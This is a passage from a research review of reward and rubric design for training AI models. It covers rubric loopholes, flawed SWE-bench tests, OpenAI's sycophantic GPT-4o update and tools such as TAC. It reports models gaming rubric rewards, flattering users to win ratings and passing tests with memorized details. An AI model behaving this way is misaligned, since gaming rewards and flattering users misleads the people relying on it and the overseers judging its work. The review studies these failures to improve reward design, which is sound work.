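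*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* already covers most of this design. Its method, ProRubric, rewrites each group of criteria as one description and adds a clause that names a disqualifying fault. Appropriateness was 34.5 without these clauses and 36.8 with them. The paper does not include a run that uses a weighted sum with new penalties, which Mahmoud and colleagues list as a next step. That run would need penalties of several sizes, because no number of minor points can make up for a very large penalty, which makes it work much like a group.

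### Did people or models write the rubrics?

The medical rubrics used for training in both papers came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. Their omissions are therefore the models' mistakes and are weak evidence of how often people leave things out. But people chose to train on these rubrics, to add up the criteria and, in some runs, to use a weak judge.

In one test, careful people wrote much better rubrics than language models did. Annotators for *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) wrote rubrics for 1,147 pairs of answers after seeing only the instruction. Language models then picked the better answer in each pair, using either the human rubric or one they wrote themselves. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people's preferences 58.0% of the time with its own rubric and 85.3% with the human one. The gap was between 22 and 28 percentage points for all seven models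 tested.

The models often missed requirements that the instruction only implied. One user asked for code that would convert every possible SQL database query into another format. The human-written rubric required an acknowledgment that this was unrealistic, but the model's rubric required particular programming tools. A judge using the model's rubric preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle every query.

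The human rubrics had two annotators and a senior reviewer, so they show what a careful team can do rather than what one busy developer would write. *RUBAS* (2026) also found that rubrics were generally stricter after people revised them, which suggests that the revisions mainly tightened criteria that were too lenient or vague.

Rubrics written by doctors have some of the same weaknesses. In HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight is for including something in the answer, and 22.5% is for being correct or avoiding faults. This is a better balance than RubricHub's, but the model whose appropriateness had fallen by half still scored higher on the detailed HealthBench rubrics, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the training had worked.

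Human-written rubrics do not prevent judge errors either. When Fan and Yoon trained a model on HealthBench, its reward rose while its score from three stronger judges fell.

### How much do the remedies help?

ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 for the smaller of two models and from 29.5 to 45.8 for the larger, without lowering coverage. The smaller model's score was still far below the 54.1 it had before training.

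A simpler method, training the smaller model to imitate example answers that came with the RubricHub data, did better on appropriateness. The model scored 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. But its score on a medical exam fell from 65.2 to 59.5, whereas ProRubric's hardly changed. Developers who doubt their rubric should probably try imitation before using the rubric as a reward.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the criteria unchanged but ignore a random selection of them at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a reward only some of the time.

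In the chest-pain example, suppose the program keeps three of the six criteria at random. The short answer scores higher when the ambulance criterion is kept, which happens half the time, and the long answer scores higher otherwise. If these are the only two answers, training no longer favors the long one, but it doesn't favor the short one either. Dropout also can't add a criterion that nobody wrote.

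The training rubrics again came from models. Ignoring about half the criteria raised the larger model's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on difficult HealthBench cases, and from 50.4% to 57.4% on research questions. These scores came from a stronger judge than the one used in training. The largest gain on HealthBench for any model size was 3.0 points. Changing the weights to emphasize the most informative criteria did worse than leaving the rubrics unchanged.

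Dropout helped mostly by slowing the decline. The larger model's HealthBench score peaked at 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with it, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have gained little from dropout.

It is hard to know when to stop training, because the training reward keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose checking how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when it can see the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this resemblance peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But stopping early is not always enough. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

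Another approach is to test the rubric for loopholes before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one model write a bad answer that meets every criterion. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also puts Paris in Asia. A second model confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. These steps can repeat for up to seven rounds.

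The revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the first drafts. The average number of criteria barely changed. Accuracy was 71.7% when a model only described possible weaknesses instead of writing a bad answer. Rubrics from the full method also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons after training, though some gains were small. For the strongest model, the win rate on one benchmark was 42.4%, compared with 41.7% using the first drafts.

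Models wrote and repaired all these rubrics, so the experiment does not show how much the method would help people. But the method is easy to use by hand, and it makes rubric writers test a case that should fail, which people often neglect to do. A doctor reviewing the chest-pain rubric could try to write a dangerous answer that scores well, and would probably soon try leaving out the advice to call an ambulance.

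Fan and Yoon's remedy, MetaRubric, gives credit only if the answer contains the required content with adequate support. It also clarifies vague criteria as training goes on. It improved accuracy on a set of medical research questions by 6.0 to 20.4 points and scores on difficult HealthBench cases by 2.5 to 3.2. Because MetaRubric changes the judging, the weights and the wording together, these gains do not show what clearer wording would achieve alone.

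### Tests that reject correct code

Somebody has to decide what to test, even though tests seem safer than rubrics because a program either passes or fails. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model is given a description of each problem and changes the code. It succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The flaws were of these kinds:

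- **Too narrow (35.5%):** The tests required a particular way of solving the problem. One set looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
- **Too wide (18.8%):** The tests checked for something the description did not ask for. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, but the description covered only one of them.
- **Other flaws (5.1%).**

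The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the rest.

Programmers had written the tests to check their own fixes. The tests were reasonable for that purpose but poorly suited to judging every other possible fix. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, it aimed to remove overly specific tests and vague descriptions. Three experts independently reviewed each candidate problem, but they still missed the 82 faulty ones. The later reviewers had an advantage because they could concentrate on problems that a good model kept failing.

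SWE-bench Verified is meant for measuring models, but developers use similar tests as rewards. A model trained on tests that are too narrow would get no reward for many correct solutions. It could earn rewards by using memorized details that it couldn't infer from the problem. OpenAI saw something like this when GPT-5.2 solved a problem whose tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem didn't mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the project's release notes.

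The audit covered only problems that o3 tended to fail, so it could not show how often tests accept wrong solutions. Tests that accept wrong solutions may be the more dangerous kind for training, because a model can learn to pass them without fixing anything.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act impulsively. The company's written principles for the model already discouraged sycophancy, but the training reward evidently did not discourage it enough.

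The best account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes an update that made a model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

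A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays exactly the same. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.7. The honest answer wins on the main signal alone. If the program adds the ratings with equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 1.3 to 1.2. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own.)

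Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior felt slightly off. They did not specifically flag sycophancy, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not test for it. The other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to rely on these results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

The trial with users was a poor check on this change because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just added to the reward. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial that counts those ratings.

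OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The company then changed how it reviews models. It said it would:

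- treat problems of behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers look good
- add tests for sycophancy
- give more weight to experts' impressions
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release

These changes are sensible, especially the first, because the testers' impressions were OpenAI's only warning. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the user ratings. That experiment would show how much of the flattery came from the ratings and how much from the other changes to the model.

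## Which tools and workflows help people write better reward functions?

OpenAI discovered a fault in its objective only after training and releasing a model. Researchers have built tools meant to reveal such faults in reward functions earlier. Some compare the reward function with a person's preferences, some divide the design problem into easier parts, and others look for settings where the reward function fails or show what it rewards. Researchers have tested only some of these tools with people, mostly in small experiments.

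### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, measures how well a reward agrees with a person about which trajectories are better. The person ranks a few trajectories, or just picks the better one in some pairs. A program then calculates the return of each trajectory and compares the two orders:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

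Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X$ counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y$ those that only the person ties. TAC is a version of Kendall's rank correlation, so it runs from −1 to 1.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* gives an example with a self-driving car. The return is 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option is a car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, for an average return of

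$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4$$

The reward therefore ranks this risky car above the parked one. Most people would rather stay parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. The reward's ranking matches the person's on the other five pairs, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If the crash penalty were more than 90, the risky car's average return would fall below zero and TAC would rise to 1.

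Ties lower the score too. Suppose the designer gives 1 for a successful drive and 0 for anything else. The parked car and the crash now tie, the risky car still wrongly beats the parked one, and the other four pairs are ordered correctly. TAC is then (4 − 1)/√(6 × 5), or about 0.55.

Unlike regret, TAC does not require a numerical form of the intended reward or a trained agent. It also stays the same if the designer multiplies every reward by a positive number or adds the safe kind of shaping that Ng and colleagues described, as long as the trajectories in each comparison start from the same states.

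However, TAC gives every pair equal weight and covers only the trajectories in the ranking. Suppose the delivery robot's designer ranks 12 trajectories. The reward puts 11 of them in the right order but ranks standing at the door first, when it should be last. Only 11 of the 66 pairs are wrong, so TAC is 0.67. If the designer leaves that trajectory out, TAC is 1, but the robot learns to stand at the door in both cases.

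The paper recommends collecting varied behavior from agents partly trained on different reward functions. In the Hungry-Thirsty grid world, scores from 12 trajectories correlated closely with scores from 1,200 across many reward functions. This is encouraging, but the 12 trajectories could still miss the loophole in a particular reward function.

### Two experiments with TAC

In the first experiment, 11 practitioners learned the rules of Hungry-Thirsty, played it themselves and received a ranking of 12 trajectories from a supposed domain expert. They then repeatedly chose between two rewards, most of which came from the participants in the study by Booth and colleagues. A choice was successful if the chosen reward trained better agents, as measured by the task metric. Everyone worked under three conditions:

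| What participants saw | Share of successful choices | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two rewards | 0.65 | 3.19 | 11.0 minutes |
| The rewards and TAC | 0.93 | 1.96 | 5.6 minutes |
| The rewards, TAC and a plot of the rankings | 0.95 | 1.83 | 6.6 minutes |

Without TAC, six of the 11 did no better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The improvements in success and workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not.

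The effect on success looks large, but the researchers used the task metric in place of a domain expert, both to rank the trajectories and to decide which choices were right. Participants could therefore do very well by picking the reward with the higher TAC without reading either reward, as a program could. The experiment shows that TAC was a good guide to these pairs and that practitioners were willing to follow it. It is weaker evidence that they understood the rewards any better, although ten of the 11 said that TAC helped them do so. The recorded times also leave out the work of ranking the trajectories, which a real expert would have to do.

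The second experiment, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, was more realistic. Another 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The weights covered factors such as progress toward the landing pad, tilt, engine use and crashes. This time a person, one of the paper's authors, provided the preferences by comparing 148 pairs of video clips. Participants could watch 15 of the pairs.

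After each change to the weights, all participants saw the return of both trajectories in each pair, and six also saw TAC. Agents trained on the final rewards from those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on rewards from the five participants without TAC. The one-sided p-value was 0.042, but a two-sided test would give about 0.08, which misses the usual 5% threshold.

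The 20% also averages very different results. With five people, a mean of 0.20 and the reported standard error of 0.20 are possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did. If one more person in the group without TAC had succeeded, the group's average would have been about 40%.

The participants without TAC could see the totals that P25 and other participants in the Hungry-Thirsty study had to work out for themselves, but most of their rewards still failed. This suggests that doing the arithmetic for people is not enough, at least when they have eight weights to balance. But no group worked without the totals, so the experiment can't show how much the totals helped.

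People with TAC still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for people without it, though they reported a 30% lower workload. When the researchers had a program fit the weights to the author's 148 comparisons, the resulting agents landed on the pad 70% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result for people with TAC. Agents trained with the simulator's built-in reward landed 100% of the time. A team that already has enough comparisons to calculate TAC should probably try fitting the weights automatically before tuning them by hand.

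### A separate reward for each environment

A designer who tunes one reward for several environments often fixes the robot's behavior in one environment and breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to write a separate reward for each environment and used a program to combine them.

Suppose Alice's robot gets a penalty of 1 for each step, and she has to choose an extra penalty for each square of grass. In one garden, the robot can cross four squares of grass or take a detour of two extra steps. She wants it to take the detour, so any grass penalty above 0.5 works. In a second garden, the robot can also cross four squares of grass, but the detour is ten extra steps. She wants it to cross the grass, so any penalty below 2.5 works. Each choice is easy on its own, and she might choose 8 for the first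 garden and 0.1 for the second.

Averaging the two penalties would give about 4, which fails in the second garden. The program looks instead at the behavior each penalty produced. The 8 is evidence that Alice wanted the detour, and the 0.1 is evidence that she wanted the robot to cross. Penalties between 0.5 and 2.5 would explain both, so they become the most probable. The program applies the model from inverse reward design once for each environment and multiplies the results:

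$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_1, \dots, \tilde\theta_N) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is a possible intended reward, $P(\theta)$ is its probability before Alice writes anything, and $\tilde\theta_i$ is the reward she wrote for environment $M_i$. The robot then plans with the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities.

Ratner and colleagues compared writing a separate reward for each environment with writing a single reward for all of them. They tested 30 online workers in a grid world and 60 more with a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Participants saw the path that a hidden reward produced and adjusted sliders until the robot followed it. Each participant used both methods, and the researchers then measured regret in new environments. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time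 on average and led to 69.8% less regret.

In the grid world study, everyone wrote the separate rewards first. Practice should have made the second task easier, which may have hidden part of the benefit of writing rewards separately, but people may also have been tired or bored by then. The robot arm study varied the order and had similar results, so the order probably doesn't explain the benefit.

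The improvement might have come from the program's inference rather than from dividing the task. To check this, the researchers also applied the inference to the rewards people had written for all environments together. This reduced the regret, but the separate rewards still did significantly better.

In three follow-up studies of 80 people each, the average benefit was smaller, at 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret, and it depended strongly on what each environment contained. The grid world had five types of terrain, and separate rewards helped most when each environment had three or four of them. With all five, participants had to balance everything at once in every environment, so dividing up the task helped little. With only two, the trade-offs were easy either way. Separate rewards reduced regret with three, five, seven and nine environments, but saved a significant amount of time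 only with five.

This is the strongest evidence that a change of workflow helps people write rewards. Its main limitation is that participants saw the right behavior and received all the terms they needed, so they could get the weights wrong but could not forget a term, such as the one for lava. Like inverse reward design, the method also assumes that each reward works in the environment it was written for.

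### Searching for environments where a reward fails

Someone still has to choose the environments. A self-driving car may face hundreds of thousands of arrangements of traffic, and a designer can look at only a few. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built a tool that chooses the next one:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in the environments seen so far.
2. The program works out which intended rewards could explain what the designer wrote, using the same model as before.
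3. It samples 64 other environments and estimates how much each would reduce its uncertainty about the intended reward.
4. It shows the designer the most informative one, and the designer revises the reward.

The program measures its uncertainty as entropy. If it assigns a 50% probability to Alice disliking lava, its uncertainty is 1 bit. Showing her another garden of dirt and grass would leave it at 1 bit. If showing her a garden with lava would raise the probability of one answer to 88%, whichever answer that was, the uncertainty would fall to about 0.53 bits, so the program would show her that garden.

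The tool searches for informative environments rather than failures, but these environments often expose failures too. If plausible rewards disagree about what the car should do, the current reward may well be wrong. In one example, the car crashed on a road with only two other cars, a failure that a tester who picked the most crowded roads would have missed.

In tests with simulated designers, the tool did better than random or crowded environments. He and Dragan then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for a car merging into another lane. The researchers counted how often the resulting behavior broke seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. Rewards written with the tool caused the fewest violations on average. The paper shows the size of the difference only in a chart and reports no significance test, so the result is suggestive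 at best. The comparison is fair, though, because the experts also saw new environments in the other conditions.

Some of the behavior that the experts rated worst, including several near-collisions, broke none of the seven rules. An automatic count of violations would have missed it, so designers benefit from watching what the car does.

The tool can propose only what the simulator contains, so it helps with omissions only when somebody else has already thought of the missing case. It would never show Alice lava, for example, if nobody had put lava in the simulator. It also has to solve a planning problem for every combination of a plausible reward and a sampled environment. This took four minutes per proposal for a very simple car, and would be impractical if each solution required hours of training.

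*CRED* (2026) instead chooses environments in which to ask people which of two behaviors they prefer. After six questions about a tabletop robot, the reward the program inferred had a median correlation of 0.97 with the intended one, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other ways of choosing questions. Participants were told what to value, so this experiment, like the slider studies, measured how well people can convey a goal they have been given.

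### From objectives to reward terms

Existing tools mostly help with the weights in a reward function. A framework published by Shi and Knox in August 2026 also covers choosing which terms to include.

The designer first lists everything they want, then asks why each item is important until the answers are goals in their own right. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways to save time, which trip duration can measure. Asking why could also expose some unsafe reward shaping. A designer who asked why a car should avoid changing lanes would probably answer that it prevents collisions, and might then penalize collisions instead.

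The second step removes redundant terms. The designer draws a diagram of which measurements cause which others. A measurement doesn't need its own term if the reward already accounts for everything that directly causes it. For example, if only speed and following distance caused hard braking, a reward that included both would not need a term for braking. An algorithm then finds the cheapest set of terms that accounts for everything on the designer's list. This should reduce double counting, a fault that Knox and colleagues check for in driving rewards.

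In the third step, the designer sets the weights by answering questions about invented trips, such as whether a faster trip would be worth a rougher ride. Each answer rules out a large share of the remaining weights.

Shi and Knox prove results about the second and third steps but did not test the framework with users. The proofs assume that the designer has the right goals and the right diagram, which is where people seem most likely to make mistakes. For instance, one of the paper's own examples uses peak acceleration as a measure of collisions, but a driver who brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian also has a high peak acceleration. The second step could also undo some of the first step's benefit, because it can replace an outcome with its causes, and rewarding causes instead of outcomes makes shaping risky.

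Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, propose a similar process in which two language models discuss the task and suggest reward terms. The user also compares pairs of invented trajectories that differ in at most two respects. The researchers guess that this makes the trajectories easier to judge, but they used simulated preferences and did not test the idea on people.

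More modest advice comes from Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*. They trained over 500 policies for a simulated human arm that points at targets, follows them or presses buttons, and turned the results into five steps:

1. Reward the arm for getting closer to the target.
2. Add a bonus for completing the task.
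3. If the bonus ends the run, raise it when the arm reaches the target but does not finish. If the arm can earn it repeatedly, keep it small.
4. Leave out penalties for effort unless the arm trembles or moves erratically.
5. If the arm does not approach the target, lower the effort penalty or raise the reward for getting closer. If it is unstable, do the opposite.

The third step would have helped the designer of the delivery robot, who set the bonus at the door too high for a reward the robot could earn at every time step.

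The researchers tested the steps on two new tasks. In one, an arm learned to type with an error rate of at most 10% after two million training steps, whereas earlier work had needed five million and a more complicated procedure. With only the bonus or only the reward for getting closer, the error rate was above 75%. These results support the first two steps, but the researchers were following their own advice. Selder and colleagues intend it for people without expertise in reinforcement learning, and no published study has tested it with them. The first step also recommends a kind of shaping that isn't guaranteed to be harmless, so users would still have to watch for loopholes.

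### Showing people what a reward values

Pictures might help people notice when rewards add up in an unexpected way. One kind of chart splits the agent's predicted future reward by source. For the delivery robot at the door, it would show these values:

| Action | From delivering | From being at the door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the parcel | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 10 |

This is roughly what a Whyline for rewards would have to show. To produce such a chart, the agent learns a separate prediction for each type of reward, and the predictions add up to the usual total:

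$$Q(s, a) = \sum_c Q_c(s, a)$$

Here $Q_c(s, a)$ is the future reward of type $c$ that the agent expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested these charts, called reward bars, on 124 students who had never taken an AI course. The students watched an agent play a simple war game and tried to predict its moves. One group saw reward bars and another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's predictions. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw only the game and the score. Afterward, all the students described how the agent made decisions.

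Students who saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. With the groups pooled, the benefit of reward bars was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the benefit of saliency maps was not (p = 0.086).

The study's most relevant result for reward designers is that few students noticed a fault in the agent, even when it was visible on the screen. The agent predicted penalties for attacking its own side when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned its predictions while it was still making random moves, so the fault came from its training rather than from the reward. About 62 students saw the reward bars, which showed the fault, but only eight of them noticed it. None of the students without the bars did.

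More information sometimes made things worse. At three of the 14 decisions, students with both kinds of picture were the worst at predicting the agent's move, and those with neither were the best. Students with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Some said they had tried to take everything into account.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers use saliency maps to explain agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. After testing such explanations on Atari games, they concluded that the maps are better for forming hypotheses about an agent than for explaining it. A designer who relies on a map to decide what a reward has taught an agent could easily see what they expect to see.

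People's opinions of a visualization are a poor guide to whether it helps. In the first TAC experiment, eight of the 11 practitioners liked the version with the plot best, although it raised their success only from 0.93 to 0.95. People who repaired household rules likewise rated good and bad tools about equally usable. This makes it hard to learn much from *MyoInteract* (2026), in which 12 people, eight of them new to reinforcement learning, set up tasks with sliders and a picture of the reward. They found it fairly easy, but nobody compared their rewards with rewards made another way. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did compare two interfaces for giving feedback on robots' behavior, but reports that its ten participants were too few to claim a significant difference.

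Nobody appears to have tested whether reward bars help people write rewards. P25's reward would make a good test, because on the longest trips to the food, the penalties for the walk back cancel the rewards for good meals. A designer who saw the bars for these penalties and rewards side by side would have a good chance of spotting the problem. The software would first have to pick the right trip to display, and a search for revealing environments could help it do so.

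### The interventions compared

The table covers the tools and advice aimed most directly at people who write or inspect rewards.

| Intervention | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAC for choosing between rewards, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* | 11 practitioners | Rewards without TAC | Share of choices that trained better agents | 0.93 against 0.65 | The task metric supplied both the preferences and the right answers |
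| TAC for tuning weights, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* | 11 practitioners | Returns without TAC | Landings on the pad | 63% against 20% | Tiny groups, and one author supplied the preferences |
| Separate reward for each environment, Ratner and colleagues | 90 online workers in the two main studies | One reward for all environments | Time, and regret in new environments | 51.4% less time, 69.8% less regret | Participants saw the right behavior and had all the terms they needed |
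| Search for revealing environments, He and Dragan | 14 robotics experts | Random or crowded environments | Broken driving rules | Fewest with the tool, size shown only in a chart | Experts from the authors' institution, very simple simulator |
| Reward bars and saliency maps, Anderson and colleagues | 124 students new to AI | Game and score only | Quality of descriptions of the agent | Significantly better with both | Measured understanding of an agent, not reward writing |
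| Sliders and a picture of the reward, *MyoInteract* | 12 people, mostly novices | None | Ease of use | Participants found it fairly easy | No measure of how good the rewards were |
| From objectives to reward terms, Shi and Knox | None | None | None | Unknown | Proofs assume the right goals and causes |
| Five steps for simulated arms, Selder and colleagues | None | Rewards with a part missing | Typing errors | At most 10% against over 75% | Only the authors have followed the advice |

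## Do preference learning and AI-written rewards remove the designer's errors?

With tools like TAC, a person still has to write the reward function. Two other approaches remove that work. In preference learning, people compare examples of behavior, and a program finds a reward that fits their answers. In the other approach, a language model writes the reward as code and revises it based on how agents trained on it behave. Nobody has to choose numbers as P25 did, but somebody still has to decide how to interpret the comparisons or how to measure success.

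### How people compare two clips

In preference learning for robots and games, people usually watch two short clips of an agent and pick the better one. A program then looks for the reward function that makes their choices most likely, much as in the case of the 148 comparisons of spacecraft landings. This requires a model of how people choose, and the standard one is the formula that developers use for language models, with a clip's total reward in place of an answer's score. Under this model, the more one clip's total exceeds the other's, the more likely people are to pick it.

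Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people do not judge clips by adding up the reward within each one. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's total, but the first clip ends before the crash can lower its total, so the formula favors the first clip. The researchers suspect that most people would prefer the second.

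They propose that people compare the quality of the decisions in each clip. Write $V(s)$ for the most reward an agent could still collect from state $s$. If chance plays no part, the decisions in a clip with total reward $R$ cost the agent

$$V(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(R + V(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

The researchers use "regret" for this loss, which comes from the moves in one clip, although elsewhere the word means the loss from optimizing the wrong reward. Their formula for preferences has the same form as the standard one, but the clip with lower regret, rather than higher reward, is more likely to be preferred.

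Suppose a robot is ten steps from its goal and loses 1 point of reward for every step. One clip shows it taking two steps toward the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard formula predicts that people will split evenly between them. But the second clip leaves the robot 12 steps from the goal instead of 8, so its regret is 4, while the first clip's is 0. The regret formula therefore predicts that 98% of the time, people will prefer the first clip.

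To compare the formulas, Knox and colleagues taught online workers the rewards in a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. Regret described people's preferences better than the standard formula did, but neither formula predicted individual answers well. The prediction error was 0.62 for the standard formula and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. At those error levels, the typical probability given to people's actual choices was about 54% under the standard formula and 57% under regret.

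The choice of formula mattered most when there were few preferences. With batches of about 18 to 90, the regret formula led to near-optimal behavior more often than the standard formula, while with 180 or more, both always did. However, the researchers had collected some of the preferences specifically to help the standard formula. Without those preferences, the standard formula produced agents that did worse than ones moving at random.

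### What the answers leave undecided

The standard formula can also bring back an error from hand-written rewards. Suppose people compare clips of equal length from the robot that loses 1 per step. A reward of +1 per step would fit their answers just as well as -1, because adding 2 to every step raises both clips' totals by the same amount. But a robot that gains 1 per step does best by never reaching the goal, so it ends up like the delivery robot waiting at the door, even though nobody added a bonus for waiting.

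Knox and colleagues report that this happened in grid worlds where runs can end early, and that the standard formula performed catastrophically until they added a fix. Many researchers avoid the problem by making every run the same length. It does not arise in ordinary chat fine-tuning, where each response counts as a single step, but it could return when developers train models on longer tasks.

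Comparing outcomes can also hide how much risk people would accept. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of losing 10 and a 50% chance of winning a prize. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, and −0.5 if it is 9. Someone who judges only outcomes will prefer winning to not gambling, and not gambling to losing, with either prize. If their answers are perfectly consistent, a program cannot learn from them whether to gamble. Someone who judges decisions would give different answers for the two prizes. This matters for tasks like driving, where the published rewards allowed far too many crashes.

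*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge decisions but the program assumes they are adding up rewards. The program then learns how much worse each action is than the best one available. The best action gets 0 and every other action gets a negative number, so an agent could pick the action with the highest number at each step. This may help explain why Knox and Stone found that human feedback suits short-sighted learners.

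### Teaching people to answer as the formula assumes

Instead of changing the formula, developers could try to influence people to choose the way it assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed people each clip's total reward or regret, trained people to calculate one of them, or changed only the question. They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to think about total reward, or with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to think about regret.

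The table shows the share of answers that matched the intended rule, first in a control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Method | People per group | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the numbers | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people on the same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
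| Change the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In all four control groups, regret matched more answers than total reward did, which supports the earlier finding. The six increases in the table are statistically significant, but the tests treat hundreds of answers from nine or ten people as independent, so the effects of training and of changing the question are less certain than they look.

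More consistent answers did not always produce a better reward. After people learned to compare total rewards in the same game, the rewards that the program learned from their answers led to relatively poor behavior. The researchers blame the standard formula, which can fail to identify the right reward even when people follow it closely. The trained people also agreed with the total-reward rule less often than people who had learned the regret rule agreed with theirs, averaging 4.2 on a seven-point scale compared with 6.3.

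Training participants on regret did not carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because these participants found it harder to focus than those trained on total reward. But the regret group rated their difficulty focusing at only 2.4 out of 7, so fatigue may not be the main reason. The control group already followed the regret rule 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

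Rewording the question is the easiest method but the least predictable. In a version of the game with random events, neither new question had its intended effect, and one significantly shifted people toward a different rule from the one the researchers had in mind.

All the participants had learned the game's rewards before they compared any clips, so they could calculate from those numbers. People who compare real robots do not have such numbers, and if they did, they could write them down directly. The regret question hardly changed participants' answers, although it looks more useful outside the laboratory because people can judge a decision without calculating anything.

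### Revising people's own rules

Comparisons can also correct an objective that someone has already written. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to draw traffic rules for a transport robot on a map of an industrial facility. The rules could mark roads, speed limits and areas to avoid, and each participant drew between 10 and 38.

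A program then showed each person up to 20 pairs of routes, with each route's duration and any areas or limits it violated. It assumed that people would break any rule to save enough time, and used their choices to estimate how much time was enough. For example, if someone accepts a route through a forbidden area to save 40 seconds but rejects another through the same area that saves 15, the smallest saving they would accept for entering that area is between 15 and 40 seconds.

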